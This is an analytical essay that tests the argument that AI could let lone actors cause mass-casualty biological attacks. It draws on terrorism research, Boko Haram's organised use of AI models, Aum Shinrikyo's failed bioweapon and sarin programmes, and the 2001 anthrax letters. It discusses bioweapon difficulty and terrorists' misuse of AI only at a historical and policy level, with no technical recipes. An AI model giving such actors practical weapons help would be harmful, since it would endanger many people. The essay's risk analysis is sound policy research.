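1. Killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability.
2. The two rarely meet in one person, and they may even be negatively correlated, so that the people most able to do it are the least likely to want to.
3. Powerful AI will give the ability to people who have only the motive.
4. So many people will have access to it that, however few of them would attack, sooner or later one will.

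He concludes that AI companies must stop their models from helping with biological weapons, and that governments may eventually have to require this.

The first premise is hard to deny, but "ability" covers several things. Amodei mentions skill, specialised training, discipline and focus, and an attacker would also need equipment and materials. He supports a law requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen orders, which would make little sense if know-how were the only obstacle. An AI model might give an attacker one part of ability without the rest.

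### Do the able lack the motive?

Amodei illustrates the second premise with a molecular biologist who has a doctorate. Such a person probably has a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose, and so is unlikely to want to kill strangers for no benefit. The "disturbed loner" who does want to kill people can carry out a school shooting but cannot release a plague.

Research on terrorists' education seems to contradict this. In 2006 Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey examined 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks, including those of September 2001 and the London bombings of 2005. More than half had attended university, and all the masterminds had degrees. More than half of those who had attended university had studied a scientific or technical subject. In *Engineers of Jihad*, Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog studied militants of several ideologies and found that engineering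 was by far the most popular subject among those who had gone to university.

Amodei answers this in a footnote. If an attack is difficult, only capable people will succeed at it, whatever the relation between ability and motive in the general population. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10,000 people in a population of one million have the necessary expertise. One expert in 10,000 wants to commit mass murder, as does one in 1,000 of everybody else. That makes one dangerous expert and 990 dangerous people without the skill. As long as the attack requires expertise, only the expert can carry it out, even though experts are a tenth as likely as others to want to. If a new technology gave everyone the skill, the number of potential attackers would rise from one to 991.

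The logic is sound and applies well to Bergen and Pandey's sample of people behind major attacks. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita made a similar argument in 2005, proposing that terrorist organisations turn away their less capable volunteers, so that attackers are better educated than their sympathisers. But by the same reasoning, evidence from successful attackers cannot confirm Amodei's premise either. To test it, researchers would need information about people who wanted to kill on a huge scale but never managed it, and few of them leave any record.

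Crimes that take little skill offer some indirect evidence for Amodei's prediction that some unskilled people would use a deadlier method if they had one. He points to school shootings, and vehicle attacks fit as well. On New Year's Day 2025, an Islamic State supporter drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. These attacks also suggest that the number of such people is small, since nearly any adult could carry one out and very few do, even among those with a grievance.

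Amodei thinks models without safeguards are approaching the point where they could help someone with a science or engineering degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon. The education research should give him another reason to worry, because militant groups already have members with such degrees, and unlike the disturbed loner, those members have colleagues and money.

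### What AI has added so far

Amodei writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. How alarming that is depends on the original likelihood, because tripling a very small chance still leaves a small chance.

Evidence from actual terrorists is scarcer. The most detailed comes from Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram and mainly concerns organisations. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both main factions of the movement set up special units to question AI models, manage paid accounts and pass advice to commanders. Each unit had five to 20 people, according to *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* from ASIS, an association of security professionals. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the models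 and had to send their questions up the chain of command. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives brought laptops to the camps of the faction aligned with the Islamic State to train selected commanders.

The factions used AI for conventional fighting, including identifying captured weapons and reviewing past attacks. One former fighter said his group had once sent 200 fighters on a mission and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. Some interviewees were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons, but HSToday reports no use of AI to pursue one.

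Accounts of the study differ on how much AI contributed. ASIS says the interviews indicate uplift. HSToday reports that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities and did not claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The former fighters probably saw real improvements, but the group got the models along with foreign trainers and new equipment, and it is hard to separate their effects through interviews. Most of the use Juelich documented was in 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now.

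The Boko Haram evidence for Amodei's third premise is mixed. It shows that violent people will take up AI eagerly and keep trying when a model refuses. But it does not show AI replacing an organisation, since making good use of AI in these factions required one.

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian looked at a wider range of cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (July 2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". Untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, which better information does not fix. One of their examples is a man charged over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. Indian investigators say he learned about explosives from both YouTube and ChatGPT. It is hard to know what ChatGPT added to what he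 learned from YouTube.

### Would anyone choose it?

Most terrorists prefer familiar weapons, which makes the ability to use other kinds matter less. By CSIS's count, guns and several kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A group can lose its members, hiding places and reputation if an attack fails, so it has good reason to stay with what works.

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin reach a similar view in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026). They write that terrorists do innovate, but usually by finding a new use for something ordinary. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA adopted a cheap pocket timer that a Swiss firm had designed to remind motorists about parking meters. The article also cites a list of nine qualities that make a weapon attractive to terrorists. Destructiveness is one, and others include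 being reliable, obtainable, simple, safe for the user and even enjoyable. Glazzard and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the list against data, but a biological weapon would rate poorly on most of the nine qualities.

Bergen's comparison of Mateen with Ivins supports the same point. Mateen, an untrained gunman, killed far more people than the letters that the FBI attributes to Ivins, one of the country's leading researchers on biological weapons. For someone who wants to kill dozens of people, a gun is the better choice. The comparison is less reassuring about someone who wants to kill millions, because no gun can do that. It also covers only what two attackers did, not the worst that either kind of weapon could do.

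Amodei writes that the "best objection" to his argument is that bad actors may not use what AI makes possible, and that he has "rarely seen" anyone raise it. That may be true of debates about AI, but among terrorism researchers it has been close to the standard view for decades. Brian Jenkins's remark about terrorists wanting an audience more than a death toll is a version of it. Amodei points out that a biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and has none of the military glamour that many violent men fantasise about. It could also take months of patient work, which most disturbed people could not sustain even with an AI model guiding them.

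But he considers all this "very flimsy protection", for several reasons. Disturbed people's motives can change for any reason or none. Ideological terrorists can be very patient, as the September 2001 hijackers were. Advances in biology might one day allow attacks on people of a particular ancestry, which would give some attackers a motive they now lack. And the wish to kill as many people as possible, however rare, "only has to materialize once".

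The example of the hijackers is weaker than it looks because, although they were patient, they belonged to an organisation that paid for them, trained them and chose their targets. Organisations of that kind have mostly shown little interest in killing indiscriminately with disease, partly because their supporters would die too. Amodei's argument depends mainly on people who combine an organised terrorist's patience with a loner's indifference to who gets hurt. Such people have existed, at least in groups. CSIS points to apocalyptic cults and to the people whom the FBI now calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society in general and want it to collapse. There are far fewer of them than there are terrorists as a whole or angry loners.

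In another footnote, he observes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and copied one another, while in the following decades murderers imitated mass shootings instead. No new technology caused the change. If he is right, ability has not determined how murderers kill, which weakens the case that AI would lead them to biological attacks. It also means that the present lack of interest in such attacks might not last, since one notorious case could inspire others to imitate it.

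The fourth premise, that one attacker is enough, depends on multiplying the number of people who have the means by each person's chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack. If a million people have the means and each has a one-in-a-million chance in a given year, the expected rate is about one attack a year. If each person's chance is one in a billion, the rate is about one in a thousand years. The number of people with access is therefore little evidence of the risk without a reasonable estimate of each person's chance, which has to combine wanting to attack, persisting for months and succeeding. Amodei gives no such estimate. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but sees a serious risk over a few years, with deaths "potentially in the millions or more".

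Defenders have access to AI as well. In a review of Cronin's book in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Deborah Avant argued that the cheap, adaptable technologies that help terrorists also help people do useful things, such as build apps to contain a pandemic. Amodei takes a similar view of cyber attacks, where he hopes defence can keep up. He is more pessimistic about biology, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccines and treatment require people to organize quickly on a large scale. That difference is a better reason to treat biology as a special case than anything in the argument about loners.

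### Where motive comes from

In both Amodei's argument and the post-2001 template, the supply of people who want to kill is more or less given, and technology changes what they can do. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage challenges this in *Beyond Misuse*, an April 2026 report for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026). He argues that AI may also create the grievances that lead to political violence, whether or not any attacker uses it.

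Veilleux-Lepage groups those grievances under three headings. AI may take people's jobs while concentrating wealth in a few companies. Governments may fail to control it, or may use it for surveillance and killing. It may also hurt people more personally, by weakening communities or directly harming individuals and their families. In many of these cases, nobody in particular made the decision that caused the harm. For example, a worker may lose a job to an AI system without any executive having singled that worker out. Veilleux-Lepage thinks these people may look for a visible substitute to blame, such as an AI executive, a local politician or a data centre.

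Two incidents that month fit the pattern. A 20-year-old allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and had written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Four days earlier, someone had fired 13 rounds into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". No court had ruled on either case when Veilleux-Lepage wrote.

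Two incidents are too few to show a trend. He also acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have the worries he describes and almost none of them attack anyone, so he claims only that grievance is a necessary background to this kind of violence. Even that claim is hard to test, because grievances against AI are now so common that nearly any attacker could turn out to have one.

The argument nevertheless exposes a gap in Amodei's second premise, which relies on skilled people having good careers and a lot to lose. In the same essay, he expects AI to disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If that happens, some highly trained people will have less to lose, and some may blame the technology. Veilleux-Lepage names two kinds of insider who could become dangerous: a worker displaced or devalued by automation, and an AI researcher who comes to believe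 the work is wrong. Both would already have skill or access, so a safeguard that keeps knowledge from novices would do little to stop them.

In Friedman's original account, globalisation gave angry people new powers and also helped make them angry, because it left many feeling overwhelmed or unable to keep pace. Joy wrote about the powers but said much less about the anger, and Bostrom treated the angry as a small, fixed share of humanity. That simplification may matter little for a catastrophe with a biological weapon, since people with a grievance against AI seem more likely to attack an executive or a data centre than to start an epidemic. It matters more for the violence Veilleux-Lepage expects, which doesn't require help from an AI model.

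## Aum Shinrikyo as a reference case

Writers who want a precedent for the superempowered individual often turn to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo. Aum is an awkward precedent for an individual, because by then it had about 10,000 members in Japan and a great deal of money. But writers have few alternatives, because biological terrorism has a tiny reference class, the set of past cases from which people judge how likely a future event is or what it would look like. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Philipp Bleek counted only two known non-state attempts to make biological weapons and spread them through the air, Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001.

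### The group

Aum's founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a partly blind acupuncturist who had failed to get into university. He opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984 and later called himself Shoko Asahara. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), a study based on interviews with former members, reports that many recruits came after a magazine printed a photograph that seemed to show Asahara floating in the air. At first he taught that spiritual practice could prevent a coming catastrophe, later that only his followers would survive it, and eventually that they should hasten it.

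By the end of 1989 Aum had about 4,000 members, of whom about 390 had become monks or nuns, which meant cutting off their families and giving Aum everything they owned. New members could pay thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood. The idea of consuming physical traces of the guru came from Seiichi Endo, who had studied viruses as a graduate student at Kyoto University and later ran Aum's biological weapons programme.

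Aum recruited many of its members at universities where Asahara lectured. Besides Endo, the leaders of its scientific work included Hideo Murai, an astrophysics graduate who had been a researcher at a steel company; Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor; and Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry.

Aum's violence began with the cover-up of a follower's death in 1988. The follower drowned during a religious exercise while Aum was seeking legal recognition as a religion, and Asahara's lieutenants secretly burned the body to avoid publicity. A few months later they strangled the dead man's friend, who wanted to leave the group. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

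Asahara ran for parliament in February 1990, along with 24 other Aum candidates. The campaign cost about $7 million, and he won 1,783 votes out of roughly half a million. He had decided beforehand to treat defeat as a sign from heaven to go ahead with destruction. Soon after the election, he ordered his lieutenants to obtain the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin, a nerve poison.

### Failure in biology, partial success in chemistry

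Endo's team made an enormous quantity of liquid in 1990, but it was apparently harmless. One member slipped into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. Followers sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace, and nobody noticed. Asahara had summoned his followers to a seminar on a southern island, where they would supposedly escape the disaster. The attacks failed, but about 1,000 people came to the seminar and many took vows.

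That autumn the police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but Aum expected a raid and dismantled its facilities. It resumed its weapons work in 1992, this time with anthrax. According to Bleek, members sprayed it from the roof of an Aum building in a residential area, the neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples that nobody tested until after the Tokyo attack. The anthrax was a vaccine strain, and there is no sign that it hurt anyone. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

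Tsuchiya did better with sarin, which he learned to make mainly from scientific literature. He succeeded in the laboratory, but a factory that about 100 members built and ran never produced any. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges whom Aum considered hostile. A few months before the Tokyo attack, Aum destroyed its purer sarin for fear of discovery. When the police seemed about to raid Aum in March 1995, members hurriedly made an impure batch and released it on five trains during the morning rush hour. Two days later officers entered the headquarters near Mount Fuji carrying a caged canary to detect poison, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

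### The death toll

Published accounts give 12, 13 or 14 deaths in Tokyo. The totals differ mainly because some victims died later, as The Japan Times (2020) explains. Thirteen people had died by the end of 1996. The fourteenth, Sachiko Asakawa, suffered severe brain damage in the attack and was bedridden until she died on 10 March 2020, aged 56. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) therefore gives 14, the best current total.

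The figure of 12 deaths looks like an early count that people kept repeating. Jonathan Tucker wrote of "a dozen" deaths in *Toxic Terror* (2000), but Zanders had given 13 the year before.

Estimates of the number injured range from Tucker's "more than a thousand" to over 6,000, partly because the sources use different measures. Danzig and colleagues give 6,000 people treated in hospital. The Japanese Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives more than 5,800 people who received compensation. The agency also counts eight deaths in Matsumoto, one more than Zanders.

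### The interviews

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, began interviewing Aum prisoners in Tokyo in 2008. The Center for a New American Security, whose board he chaired, published the resulting study in July 2011 and a second edition in December 2012. Japanese investigators had concentrated on evidence for the sarin trials. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, thought nobody had previously questioned the key members in any detail about biological weapons.

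Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, the team could not record them, and only two of the researchers spoke Japanese. The second edition corrected the first edition's claim that the sarin factory had achieved some production.

Tsuchiya, the chemist, gave 11 of the study's 25 interviews, and Nakagawa, the doctor, gave nine. Endo gave none because he was unwilling, and the rules for death row prisoners would have prevented it anyway. The team could therefore ask Tsuchiya how he made the sarin, but had to piece together the biological programme from other sources, chiefly Nakagawa, who saw it only intermittently, and the written accounts of a physicist who had worked under Endo. This gap in the first-hand evidence matters a good deal for the argument about AI. Japan executed Endo, Nakagawa and Tsuchiya in 2018, along with Asahara.

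Danzig and colleagues drew ten conclusions, and the one about skill has most influenced later debate. They argued that a trained chemist can learn much of what he needs from books, whereas growing bacteria is more like a craft. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", Danzig said at the launch, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Researchers call this know-how tacit knowledge. Endo had little of it because he had trained on viruses, while his programme used bacteria.

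Several of the other conclusions concern how Aum was organised. To keep the work secret, Asahara gave it to people he already trusted instead of looking outside for skilled people. Rank then counted for more than competence. Endo owed his seniority largely to his religious and fundraising achievements, and his programme continued despite its failures. Tsuchiya, who ranked lower, complained that superiors who understood no chemistry had overruled him. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara.

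Yet Aum kept returning to these weapons after accidents, failures and police interruptions, and eventually killed people with one of them. Nakagawa told the researchers that the group would have been mass-producing sarin within a few more years. Danzig and colleagues therefore took little comfort from the failures and compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty.

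### Would an AI assistant have helped?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) introduces its argument about biological terrorism with the Tokyo attack, and predicts that with AI assistance "similar groups could achieve far more devastating results", meaning engineered epidemics. The attack is weak support for that prediction because it used a chemical, and Aum's work with living organisms failed completely.

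In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford observed that Endo failed to turn his harmless anthrax strain into a dangerous one even though he had access to relevant written methods. Sandbrink suggested that Endo "might have succeeded with an AI lab assistant" if it had given him instructions suited to his situation and helped when an experiment went wrong. Sandbrink acknowledged that Aum also failed for other reasons.

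One of his sources on Aum is a book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, whose own work supports the opposite conclusion. She has interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argued that civilian training in biology does not transfer easily to weapons, and that experience with one organism is little help with another. A group that switches organisms, as Aum did when it moved from botulinum to anthrax, is therefore more or less starting again. If she is right, Aum's money and educated recruits were much less useful than they appeared.

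Peter Bergen also takes Aum as evidence that scientists and money are not enough, but he still warns about AI, so this reading of the past need not lead to optimism.

Whether AI would have helped depends on why Endo failed, and the evidence fits several explanations. Sandbrink's suggestion is most plausible if Endo lacked knowledge that someone could have put into words. That may well be part of the explanation, since he was a virologist working on bacteria largely from books. Danzig and colleagues also found that secrecy made it hard for him to get a second opinion, which an AI model could easily have given him. If he mainly lacked laboratory practice, written advice would have helped less, and Sandbrink doubts that AI assistants will do much for purely physical skills.

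If the main problem was instead management, good advice would have helped only if someone had asked for it and acted on it. Endo blamed the spraying equipment for his failures, while others blamed the bacteria. An AI assistant that told him his product was worthless would have threatened his position. Asahara might have consulted the assistant himself, but members who disagreed with him risked isolation or death, so it is hard to imagine anyone else reporting an unwelcome answer to him.

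Secrecy also kept Aum from recruiting specialists, and Aum avoided openly buying the organisms it wanted for fear that someone would trace the purchase. An AI adviser could have partly replaced the specialists, but it would not have helped hide a purchase. Sandbrink makes a stronger version of the argument about future AI systems that carry out scientific work with little human help. Those would let a small team do work that once took a large one, which would make the work easier to keep secret.

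The last explanation, which Bleek considered the most likely, is that Aum had the wrong materials. Two members said that the anthrax team knew it had a vaccine strain, so an AI model would not have helped by pointing this out. Endo would still have had to make the strain dangerous, which Bleek thought was almost certainly beyond the group. Bleek wrote before anyone could ask a language model for help, so his judgement does not refute Sandbrink's, but it suggests that Endo was far from success and would have needed a great deal of help from an AI assistant.

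Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that it had more causes than were needed to produce it. He thinks Aum would have struggled to grow and then spread even a dangerous strain. If so, an AI assistant that solved Endo's problem in the laboratory would only have brought him to the next one. This seems the best reading of the evidence, but it is not certain. If the obstacles had a common source, such as Endo's own limitations, a better scientist or a sufficiently good assistant might have removed several of them at once. Neither the researchers nor Aum's leaders could establish whether Endo had ever possessed a virulent strain.

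### How much one case can support

Aum is valuable evidence of how difficult a biological attack is because the group clearly wanted to carry one out and tried repeatedly. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Biological attacks are extremely rare, but their rarity is little evidence of their difficulty, since hardly any of those graduates have tried one.

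A single case can also disprove a generalisation, and Aum disproved two. Before 1995, specialists believed that terrorists might acquire weapons of mass destruction to bargain with but would not use them, according to two former Clinton officials quoted in *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012). Aum used one. It also failed to make a biological weapon despite having money and science graduates, which disproved the idea that anyone with those resources can make one.

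The Aum case is much less useful for estimating how often such attacks will happen, though people used it for that almost immediately. In July 1995 the State Department's counterterrorism coordinator, Philip Wilcox, said that a barrier had fallen and more attacks were likely. Senator Sam Nunn said the world had "entered into a new era". A few scholars disagreed, including David Rapoport, who thought conventional weapons should remain the priority, but Reader describes the sceptics as largely marginalised. So far the sceptics have been more accurate. Some analysts argue that focusing on chemical and biological weapons left the United States less prepared for the hijackings of September 2001, although Reader thinks it goes too far to say that Aum directly influenced their success.

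Aum's success rate depends on what counts as an attack. Nakagawa told Danzig that one could describe the 1990 spraying as 20 to 40 attacks, as a single series, or as no attack at all, because the liquid turned out not to contain the toxin.

Aum also faced unusually little police scrutiny. The police barely investigated the group after the Sakamoto family disappeared, even though an Aum badge was left in the family's home. Danzig and colleagues think that Aum would find it harder to build its sarin factory unnoticed today. People who rely on the case may therefore overestimate what a large group could now get away with. They may also underestimate a competent group, because Aum was inept.

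### From a cult to a lone actor

Many writers mention Aum and solitary attackers together. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns of "non-state actors like Aum Shinrikyo, ISIS, or simply disturbed individuals". A Council on Foreign Relations post about the Tokyo attack, *Lessons Learned*, asks how society should protect itself from "terrorists, messianic figures, or just embittered individuals". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) quotes a similar list, "lone wolves, terrorists, and apocalyptic groups", from the think tank that published Danzig's study.

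The term "non-state actor" makes it easy to extend lessons from Aum to individuals, because it covers both a cult of 10,000 and a person with no followers. Aum's incompetence probably also encouraged this. At Senate hearings in the autumn of 1995, the weapons expert Kyle Olson argued that if such an unsophisticated group could secretly make chemical and biological weapons, others could do the same. The argument is weaker for an incompetent individual, because Aum had the money to survive years of failed experiments and abandoned facilities, which would have ruined almost anyone working alone.

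The comparison has some basis. Bleek notes that roughly a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, and that ordinary members who helped often did so unknowingly. A lone actor would also avoid some of Aum's difficulties, such as competing with rivals and flattering a superior.

Still, those dozen people had their followers' money and labour, land, a hospital and, for several years, the legal protection that Japan gives to religions. Treating Aum as a preview of a lone actor with an AI model means assuming that these resources mattered less than the knowledge the model would supply. The chemical programme is a fair test of that assumption because Tsuchiya already had the knowledge. He still depended on the group for a laboratory and materials, and Aum needed a team to release the sarin on five trains at once.

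## The 2001 anthrax letters as a reference case

The anthrax letters of 2001, the other biological case that Bleek counted, were much closer to a lone actor's attack than Aum's case was. The US government concluded that one man sent them. But the man it identified was an Army scientist who had worked on anthrax for more than 20 years, so the letters are an odd precedent for an attack by a novice.

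### The attacks and the first suspects

The sender posted the letters in New Jersey in two batches. Letters postmarked 18 September went to NBC News and the New York Post, and letters postmarked 9 October went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Another letter apparently went to American Media, a publisher in Florida, though investigators never found it. At least 22 people developed anthrax and five of them died, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The dead were a photo editor at American Media, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. About 10,000 other people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail centre in Washington stayed shut for more than two years.

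The letters were dated "09-11-01" and contained the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". On 25 October the attorney general, John Ashcroft, said the government could not rule out a connection with the September attacks. Iraq was another suspect. Whitehair's *U.S. Under Anthrax Attack; Bioterror Source Unknown* reports that experts told newspapers only an American, Iraqi or former Soviet state laboratory could have produced the sophisticated coating on the powder in the Daschle letter. The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, answered that a microbiologist with a doctorate and a good laboratory could have made the powder.

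Some officials were sceptical of the foreign theories from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *Answers in Anthrax Probe Only Yield More Questions* quoted two Bush administration officials who had seen no link with Iraq, and a former counterterrorism chief who thought the letters' writer was a native English speaker. Even so, fear of a further attack reached the top of the government. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit, Bergen writes in the CTC Sentinel.

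### How investigators reached Ivins

The FBI and postal inspectors spent seven years on the case and investigated more than 1,000 possible suspects. For a long time they focused on Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher whom Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly called a "person of interest". He was the wrong man, and the government eventually paid him $5.8 million, according to ProPublica's *New Evidence Disputes Case Against Bruce E. Ivins*.

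Genetic analysis changed the direction of the investigation. The letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which researchers keep in laboratories, and the powder included several unusual genetic variants. Investigators tested more than 1,000 samples of the strain for four of these variants and found all four in only eight. The FBI traced those eight to a flask at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Bruce Ivins had created and maintained the flask's contents.

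The rest of the evidence was circumstantial. Ivins spent more than 31 hours in the secure laboratory on nights and weekends in September 2001, up from a couple of hours per month earlier that year, and he could not give investigators a convincing reason. The mailbox was near an office of a college sorority he had been obsessed with for decades. The Department of Justice believed he feared for the future of his anthrax vaccine research, which the attacks then revived. His former boss told ProPublica that this was wrong, because the Pentagon had already approved another year's funding.

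Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no jury heard the case. The government closed it in February 2010.

### What the science could establish

The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, to review its scientific work. *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered it. It also found no evidence of an additive to help the powder spread, which undermined the early argument for a state weapons programme. The review took no view on anyone's guilt.

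The review was more critical of the link to Ivins's flask, calling it "not as conclusive" as the government had stated. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but the same variants might have arisen independently in another laboratory's culture. According to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*, an FBI team recommended experiments in 2007 to test that possibility, but nobody did them. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), a review by Congress's auditors, added that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its results. The auditors also took no position on who sent the letters.

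The findings about the mailer's skill matter most for arguments about AI. The Department of Justice inferred from the purity of the powder that the mailer "must have possessed significant technical skill". The National Research Council could find no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the work took, because nobody knew what method the mailer had used. Ivins himself made one of the early judgements that the powder was professional work. Investigators had enlisted him to examine the powder from the Daschle letter, and he reported on 18 October 2001 that "These are not 'garage' spores."

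Other doubts concern the case as a whole. In July 2011, government lawyers defending a lawsuit by the first victim's family told the court that Ivins's laboratory lacked the equipment to make the powder. They filed a correction within days, as CIDRAP News' *DOJ defense of Army lab stirs up anthrax case controversy* (2011) reported. Prosecutors had also accused Ivins of submitting a false sample to hide his flask, but ProPublica found that he had made available at least three other samples containing the incriminating variants. Claire Fraser-Liggett, a geneticist whose work helped link him to the powder, said she would have voted to acquit. Late in its work, the National Research Council also learned of inconsistent traces of Ames DNA at an undisclosed overseas site allegedly connected with a terrorist group's anthrax programme. It asked for a fuller review, and the lead remains unresolved.

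However, a court-authorised panel of mainly psychiatrists read the FBI's investigative documents and found the case persuasive. The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) suggested that the panel's report might be the closest substitute for a trial, though a longtime FBI consultant helped write the report. Ivins still seems the most likely sender, since his unexplained hours and the location of the mailbox would count against him even if the genetic evidence were weaker. But a jury could reasonably have found the evidence insufficient to convict him.

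### What the case is evidence for

Whether or not Ivins was guilty, whoever sent the letters had obtained a dangerous laboratory strain, which Aum apparently never managed despite its money and staff. The government identified only 18 laboratories that held the Ames strain, 15 of them American, although the National Research Council doubted that the list was complete. An outsider would have needed to get the strain from a laboratory that held it or from someone who had already obtained it, and knowing more biology would not have been enough.

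The claim that one person can carry out a biological attack alone is less secure, because it depends on the government having named the right man. If Ivins was the attacker, the case fits the post-2001 template badly. He had the skill, and the motive prosecutors gave him required public alarm rather than mass death. The first letters even told readers to take penicillin. He would also be an exception to Amodei's picture of the trained biologist with too much to lose.

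Policymakers could have responded to the letters by watching insiders, restricting materials or restricting knowledge. The United States began with materials. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act three weeks after the first death, when nobody knew who the attacker was. The act barred "restricted persons", including fugitives, illegal immigrants and people convicted of serious crimes, from possessing listed pathogens. Whitehair noted that the rule mirrored the gun laws. According to the CDC, the 2002 law then made the attorney general responsible for a security check on everyone who needed access to the pathogens.

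Ivins kept his access for years under these rules. CBS News reported that the Army gave him a security clearance in September 2004 and removed his access to the Ames strain only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house. According to Lawfare, the court-authorised panel concluded that his "decades-long history of mental problems" should have disqualified him from working with dangerous pathogens. A check for criminal convictions would not have revealed that history.

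The emphasis moved to insiders after the FBI named Ivins in 2008. A federal advisory board defined the insider threat in its minutes as the misuse of pathogens by people who have access to them through their research (NSABB, 2009). The National Academies' *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) observed that many of the new proposals aimed to identify dangerous individuals before they could act. In October 2012, 11 years after the attack, the government published a rule that created a top tier of agents. Laboratories had to assess employees before giving them access to that tier and monitor them afterwards, according to the CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012).

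The letters gave little reason to restrict knowledge, since the main suspect, Bruce Ivins, had acquired his over decades of legitimate work. Oversight of risky research also grew in these years, but the Ivins case was a reason to control who could handle pathogens and how samples were kept.

AI developers have mostly restricted knowledge, which is understandable because their models supply knowledge and they cannot control access to laboratory materials. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher interviewed by Transformer, would go further than filtering answers and exclude the microbiology of infectious disease from the training data. To restrict materials, people in the AI debate most often recommend that DNA manufacturers screen their orders, which no American law required when Transformer examined the question in early 2026. Screening would not have affected the 2001 letters, because the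 mailer used an existing strain and did not need to order DNA.

AI developers also vet users, giving trusted ones fuller access, but the Ivins case suggests that such vetting can fail. Ivins had two decades of experience at an Army laboratory, later held a security clearance, and was well enough regarded that the investigators asked for his help. An AI company checking his credentials would very probably have approved him. The 2012 rule addressed this problem by requiring monitoring after approval. AI companies can in some ways do this better than a laboratory, because they can review what a user asks a model to do. But they see little of a person's behaviour elsewhere, and the warning signs about Ivins were mostly in his private life.

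### From one expert to many novices

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) presents the letters as the historical precedent for people using AI to make CBRN weapons. Chin acknowledges that the perpetrator had expert knowledge and highly sophisticated equipment. He then cites a forecast that AI-driven biotechnology will make biological weapons easier and cheaper to develop, and raises the concern that people "with less specialized knowledge and resources" could carry out similar attacks.

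That concern may be justified, but the letters do very little to support it. They show at most what an expert could do with a dangerous strain and a government laboratory. Only the forecast concerns people who have neither. The attack was also far smaller than the paper's example of a catastrophe, which is several million deaths. The letters killed five people with inhalation anthrax, which does not spread from person to person.

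How much a model might have helped a novice repeat the attack depends partly on how much skill it took to make the powder, which the National Research Council could not determine. If it took rare skill, a model that supplied the skill would remove a real obstacle, though the novice would still need the strain and somewhere to work. If it took only modest skill, something else must have been stopping most people, and a model would change less. Chin repeats the government's view of the mailer's skill without mentioning the doubt about it. Some researchers think AI could also help with practical matters, such as setting up a makeshift laboratory. That would strengthen the argument about novices, but it is a prediction, and the letters are not evidence for it.

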